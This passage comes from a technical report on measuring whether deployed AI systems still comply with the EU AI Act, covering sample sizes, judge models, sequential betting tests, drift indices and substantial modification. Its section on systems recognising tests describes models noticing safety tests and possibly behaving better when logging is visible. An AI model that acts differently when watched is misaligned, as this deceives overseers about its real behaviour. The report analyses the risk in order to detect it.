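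The study is small in other ways too. Dussert wrote the questions and the right answers herself, and puts the uncertainty for each criterion at roughly 15 to 30 percentage points either way. Her results are enough to show that companies shouldn't trust a small judge without testing it, but not to rank the four models reliably.

#### Stronger models

Larger models have done much better on a related task. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems, including tools for hiring and credit scoring. They steered two thirds of the excerpts towards non-compliance with the Act. Three people with legal training and ten language models then rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

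The researchers compared each model with the middle of the three human ratings, using weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The score weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.863 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.849. Gemini's rating was within one point of the human rating for 113 of the 120 excerpts. Gemma 3, from the same family as one of Dussert's judges, scored 0.696.

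The weakest model, OpenAI's o3 mini, scored 0.624 and erred mostly by being too lenient. It rated 54.2% of the excerpts as more compliant than the human experts did, and only 1.7% as less compliant. Leniency is the worse error for a compliance judge, because a system that passes is unlikely to be investigated. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts overall.

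These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones are probably better. But the human ratings limit what this test can show. Agreement among the experts was only 0.651 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha. When they rated risk management for one credit scoring system, two experts gave a 5 and the third gave a 1. Even close agreement with the middle rating doesn't show which expert was right. The test also doesn't show that Gemini was more reliable than the lawyers, because the middle of three ratings is steadier than any one person's.

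The two studies don't isolate the effect of model size, because their tasks differed. Dussert's judges read replies to users, while Marino and colleagues' judges read documents about systems. Such documents may describe oversight that doesn't exist. Continuous monitoring still lacks evidence on how closely a strong model's judgments of a deployed system's outputs match the ratings of several independent experts.

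Until someone provides it, judge models seem best suited to choosing which cases people should review. Dussert suggests using disagreement between several judges to flag cases for human review. This is sensible as long as people also check some of the cases on which the judges agree, since judges will agree when every one of them is too lenient.

### When the metric becomes the target

A metric can improve because the system got better or because someone found an easier way to raise the number. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Compliance metrics are especially vulnerable to this because a provider can lose sales or face a fine if the number is bad.

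ACME, for example, declares its recruitment tool's accuracy as 90% agreement with experienced recruiters. Suppose ACME changes the screen so that recruiters see the tool's ranking before they form their own opinion. Many will go along with it, and agreement might rise to 97%. The declared metric would improve even though the tool hadn't changed and oversight had become worse. ACME could avoid this by having some recruiters rate a sample of applications without seeing the ranking.

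Dussert's oversight questions would be even easier to satisfy. One is whether a reply about an important decision recommends that a person check it first. ACME could raise its score by adding that recommendation to every reply, even if the employer had no one to check them.

Documents carry the same risk. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could "game" judge models by changing their technical documentation. A provider could run its documentation through a judge model, rewrite the weak passages and repeat until the score was high enough. Some revisions would usefully add missing information, but others would only add phrases that the judge model scores highly.

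Targeting a metric can lead to real improvement. For example, ACME might stop its support assistant from copying phone numbers in order to lower its leak rate. To tell a real improvement from a cosmetic one, ACME can compare the metric with a measure it didn't try to improve. A falling leak rate is more convincing if people who read a random sample of summaries also find fewer phone numbers. The comparison works only while the engineers have no access to the sample, since they could otherwise optimise for that too.

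### When the system recognises the test

Some systems behave better in tests than in use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test equipment measured emissions correctly, but the cars rarely ran that way in normal driving.

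An AI system can also come to behave differently in tests than in use without anyone intending it. Language models learn from text and practice material, some of which resembles the tests that developers later give them. Since 2025, developers have reported that some models write during a safety test that the situation looks like a test. This doesn't prove that the model would behave differently outside the test, but it makes a good result harder to interpret.

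The bias test in *Governance-as-Code* shows how a model might recognize a test. If the test requests all come from one template, with stock names and no spelling mistakes, they won't look much like real customers' messages. A model that has learned to be careful with such requests could pass and still treat real customers unequally. ACME's 20 invented applications have the same problem, since recruiters who suspect an application is fake may read it more closely than usual.

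Records of real use help because they show what the system did when the outcome mattered to a real person. The scenarios weren't invented, so the system had nothing artificial to recognise. If ACME measures leaks in the summaries its support staff received, it doesn't have to assume that the assistant behaves the same way in real use as it does in a test.

Such records don't solve the problem completely, for several reasons:

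- The system may be able to tell whether someone is recording it. If only some customers allow logging and their requests carry a visible label, a model could learn to behave better when the label is present. Monitoring should therefore leave no trace in what the model reads.
- Rare situations may never appear. A year of ordinary support tickets says little about how the assistant would respond to a determined attacker, so ACME still has to stage some attacks.
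- The records don't contain the right answers. In an invented application, ACME knows which ranking is wrong. In a real one, somebody has to work it out afterwards, with all the difficulties of judging who was qualified.
- A new version has no record of use yet. ACME can replay old tickets through it, but the dates may reveal that they are old. If the system also looks things up or sends messages, the replay has to simulate the responses, which brings back some of the artificiality.

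ACME therefore needs both kinds of evidence and can learn from comparing them. Suppose the support assistant leaks personal data in 0.1% of test summaries and 0.6% of similar real ones, and the difference is too large to be chance. Either the test tickets are easier than the real ones or the assistant behaves differently when it detects a test. ACME might need further experiments to find out which, but either way it should stop using the test result as evidence of how the assistant behaves with customers.

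## How much data does it take to show that a system still complies?

The 0.3% leak rate in ETSI's sample report describes only the items ACME scanned, and another sample of the support assistant's work would have given a different figure. The report omits the sample size, which mainly determines how strong the figure is as evidence that the assistant meets the 0.5% limit.

### What 3 leaks in 1,000 outputs prove

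Suppose ACME picked 1,000 outputs at random and correctly counted 3 leaks. If the true rate were 0.5%, samples of this size would contain 5 leaks on average, but about one in four would contain 3 or fewer. Finding 3 is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is below the limit.

Statisticians express this with an upper bound. For *k* leaks in *n* outputs, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which only 5% of samples would contain *k* leaks or fewer:

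sum over *i* from 0 to *k* of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* outputs from *n*. For 3 leaks in 1,000, the solution is about 0.77%. That is above 0.5%, so the sample doesn't show compliance. It doesn't show a breach either, since the matching lower bound is about 0.08%.

| Leaks in 1,000 outputs | What ACME can conclude with 95% confidence |
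|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The true rate is below 0.5%: compliance shown |
| 2 to 9 | Neither |
| 10 or more | The true rate is above 0.5%: breach shown |

No breach was detected in either of the first two rows, but only the first shows compliance. ETSI's comparison uses a different criterion, passing any sample with up to 5 leaks. An assistant with a true leak rate of 0.7%, well over the limit, would pass in about 30% of samples of this size.

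*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes the stricter rule. A public authority would set the acceptable failure rate, and a system would get a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure rate did not exceed it. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the provider, which seems fair because the provider can collect more data. But a good system can easily fail when the sample is small. An assistant with a true rate of 0.3% would have 0 or 1 leaks in only about 20% of samples of 1,000.

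### How many outputs are enough

A sample of 3,650 outputs with 11 leaks also has a rate of 0.3%, and its upper bound is just under 0.5%. Roughly 3,600 outputs are therefore enough if ACME happens to measure exactly 0.3%. But even if the true rate is 0.3%, ACME would find more than 11 leaks in a sample this size, and fail, about 40% of the time.

To pass 90% of the time, ACME needs about 8,600 outputs, of which at most 32 may contain leaks. A common approximation gives nearly the same answer, about 8,700:

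*n* ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.005 × 0.995) + 1.282 × √(0.003 × 0.997)) ÷ (0.005 − 0.003)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing an assistant that leaks at exactly 0.5% to one in twenty. The 1.282 gives an assistant that leaks at 0.3% a 90% chance of passing. The required sample grows very quickly as the true rate approaches the limit:

| True leak rate | Outputs needed to pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|
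| 0.1% | about 1,550 |
| 0.2% | about 3,400 |
| 0.3% | about 8,600 |
| 0.4% | about 39,000 |

If an assistant never leaks, checking about 600 outputs could be enough to show that it complies. ACME can therefore check far fewer outputs if it makes the assistant safer, while a provider whose system barely complies may never be able to prove that it does.

These numbers apply to each verdict. To show compliance every week, ACME needs about 8,600 outputs every week. It could combine several weeks, but the average could then hide a bad one.

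### When the scanner makes mistakes

So far the count has been perfect, but real scanners miss some leaks and flag some clean outputs. Sensitivity is the share of real leaks that the scanner flags, and specificity is the share of clean outputs that it correctly leaves alone. The share of outputs it flags is then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

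true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed rate of 0.3% can mean very different things:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate behind an observed 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9% | about 0.25% |
| 50% | 99.99% | about 0.58% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 0% |

With the first scanner, the assistant's true violation rate is lower than the measured 0.3%, and with the second, it is over the limit. With the third, false alarms alone would explain the whole 0.3%. Dividing the measured rate by the sensitivity, as ACME did with its 100 invented tickets, is the special case for a scanner that never raises a false alarm.

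The correction depends on accurate estimates of both error rates, and specificity is hard to estimate precisely enough when leaks are rare. Suppose ACME's staff run the scanner on 2,000 outputs they know are clean, and it flags 2. The best estimate of specificity is 99.9%, but the data are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.3%. With 80% sensitivity, the corrected leak rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.35%.

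Checking too few examples can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the formula to a judge model that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the estimate of specificity rested on only 3 examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a related problem with weak judges. If sensitivity and specificity add up to slightly more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which greatly magnifies small errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose the hand-checked examples that makes the interval narrower.

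The formula also assumes that the scanner's error rates haven't changed since ACME measured them, so ACME would have to keep testing the scanner on recent tickets.

### Looking every week

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate sounds reliable, but ACME runs it 52 times a year. If the tests are independent and the assistant sits exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

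1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

An assistant well below the limit would cause fewer false alarms. Repeated testing can also favour the provider. If ACME's true rate were exactly 0.5% and it tested for compliance at the 5% level every week, it would have a 93% chance of at least one passing week in a year to show a customer.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. Each test then gets about 0.1%, and ACME needs 14 leaks instead of 10 in 1,000 outputs to declare a breach. If the leak rate doubled from the limit to 1%, the chance of detecting the increase in any given week would fall from about 54% to 14%.

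Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated both problems in a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They recalculated a standard bound, designed to be wrong 10% of the time, as new data arrived. It had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs. Bonferroni-style corrections produced much wider bounds than a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

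### Tests that stay valid at every look

That method treats monitoring as a bet. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the assistant leaks in more than 0.5% of outputs. Every clean output multiplies her money by 0.995, and every leak multiplies it by 1.995. If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, the bet is fair, because

0.995 × 0.995 + 0.005 × 1.995 = 1

If the true rate is lower, she loses money on average. Ville's inequality limits her chance of ever reaching $20 in a fair or losing game to 1 in 20. ACME can therefore update her balance after every output, raise the alarm when it reaches $20, and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% however long the monitoring lasts.

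After 1,000 outputs, the sceptic has about $7 if there were 10 leaks and about $28 if there were 12, which is enough to set off the alarm. A test planned for exactly 1,000 outputs needs only 10 leaks to set it off, so ACME needs two more leaks in exchange for being able to look at any time. If the true leak rate is 1%, the alarm goes off after about 1,500 outputs on average.

ACME can also reverse the bet to show compliance. Each clean output multiplies the money by 1.002, and each leak multiplies it by 0.602. If the true leak rate is 0.3%, the balance reaches $20 after about 6,400 outputs on average, fewer than the 8,600 the fixed test needs. However, about one run in ten takes more than twice the average.

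Showing that a system still complies takes stronger assumptions than showing that it has exceeded a risk limit. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) develops a betting test that detects when a system exceeds a risk limit, whatever kind of change causes it. The test assumes that the right answer arrives after each decision and that the loss from one mistake has a known maximum. The paper gives the reversed test, which shows that the risk is below the limit, only for data that keep coming from the same distribution. This makes sense because a good record from January doesn't guarantee compliance in June if the inputs have changed.

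#### Confidence sequences

With a confidence sequence, ACME can recalculate a range for the true rate after every output, with a 95% chance that all of these ranges contain the true rate. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide when to stop sampling. Sampling ends once the whole range is above or below the limit, which settles whether the system complies.

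The choice of formula matters enormously here. The range in that paper extends from the measured rate by

√(ln(2 × log₂(2*n*) ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2*n*)

in both directions. With a measured rate of 0.3% and a limit of 0.5%, ACME would need about 840,000 outputs before the range cleared the limit. The formula has to work for any error rate, including 50%, where results vary far more than they do for rare leaks. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds which adapt to the observed variation are much tighter. An auditor should therefore ask which bound a provider uses, because a valid but wasteful one could leave a real breach unproven for years.

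#### What the tests found, and a weakness

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method compares an upper bound on the error rate before release with a lower bound on the error rate in use. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than an agreed tolerance. The method needs correct answers for at least some cases. It assumes that the cases are independent and that the loss per mistake is bounded, but it allows the data to drift in any way.

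They tested it on a model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Shifting and distorting the digits' position consistently pushed the error rate past the tolerance, though these changes would hardly bother a person, while blurring the images or drawing a zigzag over them did not. People can evidently misjudge which changes are serious, so it helps to measure the errors directly.

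When data drift, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which responds slowly to change. If ACME's assistant leaks at 0.3% for a year and then jumps to 1%, the average takes almost five months to pass 0.5%, even with perfect measurement. The sceptic has a similar problem, because after a long good period she has almost nothing left to bet. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and responding to the first one that raises an alarm. If ACME started a test every week, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, false alarms would come at least 100 weeks apart on average.

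### When the right answers are late or missing

A person can check a summary for phone numbers the same day, but employers find out much later whether ACME's recruitment tool recommended good people, and lenders wait months to see who repays. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period". During it, a provider can report on old decisions or rely on indirect signs, but neither directly measures how the system is performing now.

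*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a betting test keeps its guarantee when answers arrive late, as long as the delay is unrelated to the outcome and the test processes answers in the order they arrive. In recruitment, the delay probably does depend on the outcome. An employer may notice a bad hire within weeks but confirm a good one only at the yearly review, so the first answers would make the tool look worse than it is.

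Missing answers need similar care. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes answers that are missing by chance from those whose absence depends on the data. If ACME randomly chooses which outputs its staff read, the unread ones should resemble the read ones. Customer complaints are not a random sample, because customers complain only about what they notice.

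When the limit is as low as 0.5%, leaving even a few outputs unread can change the result. Suppose ACME samples 8,600 outputs, and its staff find 20 leaks but skip 86 outputs, or 1%, because the tickets are very long. If a third of those 86 contain leaks, the rate in the whole sample is about 0.57%, not the 0.23% ACME found. ACME should either read the skipped outputs or count them as leaks.

#### Using a model to fill the gaps

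*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human judgments with many from a model. In ACME's case, a judge model might flag leaks in 0.6% of 15,000 outputs that nobody has read. In another 1,000 outputs that people also check, the judge flags 0.5% and people find leaks in 0.3%. The judge therefore overcounts by 0.2 percentage points, so the estimated overall leak rate is 0.6% − 0.2% = 0.4%.

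A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the sample that people review is drawn at random from the current data. A sample of easy tickets would give the wrong correction.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one human-checked case and 15 unchecked cases at each step:

| Task | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with the combined method | Alarm with human answers only |
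|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Answering increasingly hard questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

A method that used no human answers raised no alarm on the images during the experiment. The combined method shortened the delay by about 20% for images and 12% for questions, a useful but modest gain. Stronger judges helped more, with the average alarm on the questions coming at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest judge. But the experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would mean longer delays.

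### Small groups

A large sample can still include too few outputs from a small group to show compliance for that group. If 5% of ACME's tickets are in French, a random sample of 8,600 outputs contains about 430 French ones. Even if none of them leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate for French tickets is about 0.7%, so ACME can't show that French-speaking customers get the protection it promises. It could sample more French tickets and give each less weight in the overall rate. But testing many groups brings back the problem of repeated looks. If ACME tests twenty languages with a 5% false-alarm rate each, and the leak rate in every language is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

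Comparisons between groups need even more data. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a sceptic who bets that a model treats two groups differently. In the basic version, an auditor receives one prediction from each group at every step, and the sceptic gains when the difference goes the way she bet. If the average gap between the groups is Δ and the permitted false-alarm rate is α, the expected time until the alarm grows no faster than

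(1 ÷ Δ²) × ln(1 ÷ (Δ² × α))

Halving the gap therefore takes a little more than four times as much data. The size of the smaller group also limits how quickly the steps can proceed, since each one needs a member of that group.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with conventional tests on credit, census and health insurance data. At the same rate of false alarms, the betting test almost always detected unfair models sooner. A conventional test repeated without correction was sometimes faster, but only because it raised so many false alarms. The betting test also still worked when a fair model was replaced by an unfair one after 400 steps. It is not guaranteed to catch a gap that opens and then closes, so a few weeks of discrimination could go unnoticed.

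If ACME compares its recruitment tool's error rates instead of its shortlisting rates, the small group shrinks further, to those members for whom ACME knows the right answer.

### Rare and serious harms

If a failure is serious enough, the acceptable rate may be one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant stays below that rate, ACME would need about 3 million outputs without a failure. At 10,000 outputs a week, this would take almost six years, and ACME would surely replace the assistant before then.

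Aviation has an even stricter limit. Levy and Perl cite a maximum failure probability of one in a billion per hour for functions such as flight control. Showing this by observation alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Aviation rules therefore also cover how engineers develop and check the software, with records that trace each step.

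Levy and Perl propose a statistical shortcut for estimating how often a neural network would fail. Software makes many small random changes to an input and records the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to those scores and calculates the failure rate from the curve. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, the results were within 1% of the true probabilities. But the bell curve doesn't fit every system, and the fit is hardest to check at the extreme end, where one-in-a-million failures lie. The method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

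A low leak rate is thus little reassurance about the worst leaks. The rate also gives a leaked first name the same weight as a leaked full medical history. ACME would do better to track serious leaks separately, investigate every one, and run staged attacks that make them more likely to appear.

### Mistakes that come in groups

The sample sizes above assume that one leak says nothing about the next. In practice, a single customer may send ten similar tickets, and the assistant may make the same mistake in all of them. For groups of *m* outputs whose results have correlation *r*, the sample is worth only

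effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If 1,000 outputs come from 100 customers with ten tickets each, and the correlation between outputs for the same customer is 0.2, they carry about as much information as 357 independent outputs. ACME would then need about 24,000 outputs instead of 8,600. Sampling one ticket from each customer would require fewer outputs.

If ACME already has the grouped data, it can draw whole customers at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measure how much the leak rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with 82 scientific papers, keeping all the comparisons from one paper together, and included the uncertainty in a judge model's error rates at the same time.

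Betting tests have this problem too. The limit in Timans and colleagues' test applies to the expected loss given everything seen so far. Once a faulty template has caused one leak, the next ticket with that template is much more likely to leak, so a burst of leaks can set off the alarm even if the yearly average is fine. ACME may well want that alarm, but it shouldn't report it as proof that the yearly rate is too high.

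### What drift can and cannot reveal

Drift measures are attractive because many of them need no right answers. ETSI's sales forecaster relies on the Population Stability Index. For the earlier case in which returning customers go from half of all orders to three quarters, the calculation is

(0.75 − 0.50) × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.50) + (0.25 − 0.50) × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 0.10 + 0.17 ≈ 0.27

ETSI cites a common rule that treats values below 0.1 as stable, values from 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and anything higher as major drift. The forecaster's index stays above its limit of 0.20 for three days in a row, and the report changes the status to "non-conformant (temporary)".

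#### False alarms in small samples

The usual limits do not depend on sample size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that the index's threshold for statistical significance falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of categories. With no drift and a very large training set, the index averages roughly the number of categories minus one, divided by the sample size. For ten categories, this average is 0.18 with 50 orders, almost at ETSI's limit, and 0.009 with 1,000 orders.

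*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect using census data. Singh drew a fresh sample every day for 30 days, and an alarm went off when the index passed 0.2. All the samples came from the same data, so every alarm was false.

| Records per day | Average days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, raised false alarms on an average of fewer than 0.5 days per month at every sample size. Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms further, but his detailed counts are identical with and without it. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% significance level would normally raise at least one false alarm on about half of all days, so the version reported as uncorrected may already have included a correction.

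A large retailer has enough orders to avoid this problem. Three days above 0.20 would almost certainly mean that its customers had changed, but not necessarily that the forecasts had become worse.

#### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Suppose the forecasts are off by 6% for returning customers and 12% for new ones. When each group makes up half of the orders, the average error is 9%. When returning customers make up three quarters, it falls to 7.5%. The index is now at 0.27, so the system fails its drift check even though its average error has fallen. Retraining might cost money and introduce new faults for no benefit.

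Even measures of a model's accuracy can change with the mix of cases. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) therefore monitors a credit model's calibration slope, which shows whether its predictions are too extreme or too cautious.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Solozobov tested several drift indicators on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud detection dataset, with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. Together, the indicators detected every shift that changed the inputs. They missed the cases in which the link between transactions and fraud changed while the transactions looked the same, which is what real fraudsters try to achieve. A better indicator of the same kind wouldn't help, because the data it examined would contain no sign of the change.

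Raising the alarm limit doesn't solve the problem either. *KAISEN* (2026) tested three limits on medical risk models in 48 simulated runs. The higher limits reduced false alarms but delayed the detection of real drift, and none caught it in every run. The paper recommends no default because the right limit depends on how much a degraded model harms patients before the alarm and how much work a false alarm causes.

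If the index for ETSI's forecaster is above 0.20, the operator could immediately compare the latest forecasts with actual sales, and retrain the forecaster only if the errors have grown.

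## Which changes make earlier evidence invalid?

Suppose ACME checks 8,600 of its support assistant's outputs over four weeks, the number it needs to show that the leak rate is below 0.5%. After the third week, an engineer rewrites the assistant's instructions so that its summaries quote more of each ticket. The first 6,450 outputs contain 13 leaks and the last 2,150 contain 17. ACME can have up to 32 leaks and still pass, so its total of 30 is low enough. But three quarters of the sample came from the assistant before the rewrite, and the version now in use leaked in about 0.8% of outputs.

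To avoid this mistake, ACME has to know which version produced each piece of evidence, and in what setting.

### What identifies a version

The model's name isn't enough to establish whether earlier evidence still applies, because other parts of the system can change. *Governance-as-Code* reports that the company behind the advisory chatbot rebuilt its collection of reference documents every week. Three rebuilds over six weeks raised the share of made-up answers from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions, although the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) stayed the same.

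*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal for linking evidence to deployment decisions, therefore attaches a list of "configuration pins" to each piece of evidence. A similar list for ACME might look like the one below, in which a fingerprint is a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes.

| Part | What to record | A change that is easy to overlook |
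|---|---|---|
| Model | A fingerprint of the weights, or the supplier's dated version name | The supplier changes the software that runs the model |
| Prompts | The full text of the standing instructions | An engineer edits one sentence |
| Retrieved documents | A fingerprint of the collection, and the version of the search software | A weekly rebuild adds documents |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool's version, and what the system may do with it | The tool's owner changes what it returns |
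| Filters and controls | Leak filters, approval steps, monitoring software | Someone makes a filter less sensitive |
| Settings | Sampling temperature, maximum length, cut-offs | A customer lowers a cut-off |
| Memory | A snapshot of what the system has stored | The system adds to it in every conversation |
| Setting | Users, purpose, languages, connected systems | Staff find a new use |

A change in one AI system can invalidate the evidence for another system connected to it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The scoring system's provider recalibrates it on more recent patients, and its scores become more accurate. The ward system may now perform worse even though it hasn't changed, because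 its provider tested it with the old scores.

### The AI Act's test: substantial modification

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but not after every new version. This applies even if the system stays with its current deployer. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

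*Governance-as-Code* reads the definition narrowly and treats rebuilding a document collection as below the threshold because the weights stay the same. Schnurr's much broader list of changes that could affect compliance includes new data sources, revised prompts, weaker safeguards and different arrangements for human oversight. His reading fits the text better because the definition refers to a change to an AI system, not to its model. A better defence for the chatbot's company would be that it had planned the weekly rebuilds. The wording leaves open whether planning a change is enough if nobody assessed its effects.

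Schnurr describes several changes to a recruitment tool much like ACME's, and only one has a fairly clear answer.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| An employer also ranks its own staff for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos | Probably, unless the initial assessment covered it |
| The employer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of entry-level shop jobs | Unclear; much depends on how the provider described the purpose |
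| The employer retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications | Unclear, because error rates may shift between groups |
| The employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the provider's settings menu | Unclear, because the risks may change although the software hasn't |
| The provider switches to a newer language model | Depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it |

A substantial modification can also change who is responsible. An employer that makes one becomes the provider of the modified tool and takes on a provider's duties, which an HR department trying out a video feature may not expect.

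It is also uncertain whether an improvement counts. If retraining raises the tool's accuracy from 90% to 94%, the retraining has arguably "affected" compliance. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product law, treats a change as substantial only if it creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. That rule seems more sensible, as long as the provider checks that the better average doesn't hide worse results for some applicants.

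Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. These were still in preparation in June 2026. Schnurr suggests that they list changes that do and don't qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical devices does. Apple and Microsoft are members of CERRE, the think tank that published his paper, and such companies would benefit from predictable rules. Small providers would benefit too, because they have fewer lawyers to argue about unclear ones.

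According to the Blue Guide, even when a change is substantial, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. To rely on the earlier tests, the provider still has to know which aspects those are.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid many new assessments by planning ahead. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical documentation to describe, where applicable, any changes the provider has determined in advance and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. Under Article 43(4), such changes are not substantial modifications in systems that keep learning after release. The result is much the same for other systems, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned.

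The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with this idea. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices. The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI software recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of each planned modification
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with criteria it must meet
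- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without asking again, as long as it follows the protocol.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 with a change control plan. The software guides medical staff who aren't ultrasound specialists as they take images of a patient's heart. The FDA's rule for this type of product requires a protocol that identifies the level of change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also include the metrics, acceptance criteria and methods for testing the changes it covers. Retraining the software on more heart images could fit in such a plan, but guiding scans of a different organ would be a new use.

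The AI Act's version is looser in two ways. Annex IV doesn't expressly require acceptance criteria for each planned change, so a provider might write "upgrades to the language model" and claim to have foreseen nearly any later change. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider reviews the plan. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which determines who later has to reassess what.

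ACME could voluntarily adopt the FDA's approach. It can't assess a language model that doesn't exist yet, but it can specify which tests any replacement must pass, on which data and at what thresholds, and what happens if a replacement fails. A market surveillance authority could then check replacements against that specification.

### Small updates that add up

Many systems change through a long series of small edits. In the chatbot's case, staff changed the prompts three times in eight weeks. They saved every version, but none of the changes led to a compliance review.

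Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined this problem in AI companies that use their most capable models internally, where no customer needs a stable product. They imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then trains further every day in February. By March its capabilities may be very different, though the company could describe each day's change as immaterial. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires a company to update its safety report when a change has "materially undermined" the earlier safety case, and the company judges whether that has happened. California's and New York's frontier AI laws also require quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, but they too let companies define which changes count.

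Even an honest company could miss the overall change if it compared each version only with the one before. Suppose ACME requires a full retest when an update raises the leak rate by more than 0.05 percentage points. Six updates that each add 0.04 points would raise the assistant's leak rate from 0.30% to 0.54% without triggering a retest.

In practice, ACME would have trouble measuring such small steps at all. To detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ nine times out of ten, with a 5% false-alarm rate, it needs roughly this many outputs from each version:

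*n* ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting a rise from 0.30% to 0.34% takes about 340,000 outputs, while detecting a rise from 0.30% to 0.54% takes about 12,400. Small rises between consecutive versions can add up to a larger one that is easier to detect, so ACME should compare every new version with the one it originally assessed.

### Systems that keep learning

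If ACME's recruitment tool adjusted its weights every night using recruiters' decisions, each adjustment would create a new version. The exemption in Article 43(4) covers these changes only if ACME determined them in advance, and Schnurr adds that they must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. ACME might specify that agreement with recruiters must stay above 88%, and that the rates at which the tool overlooks qualified men and qualified women may differ by at most 3 percentage points.

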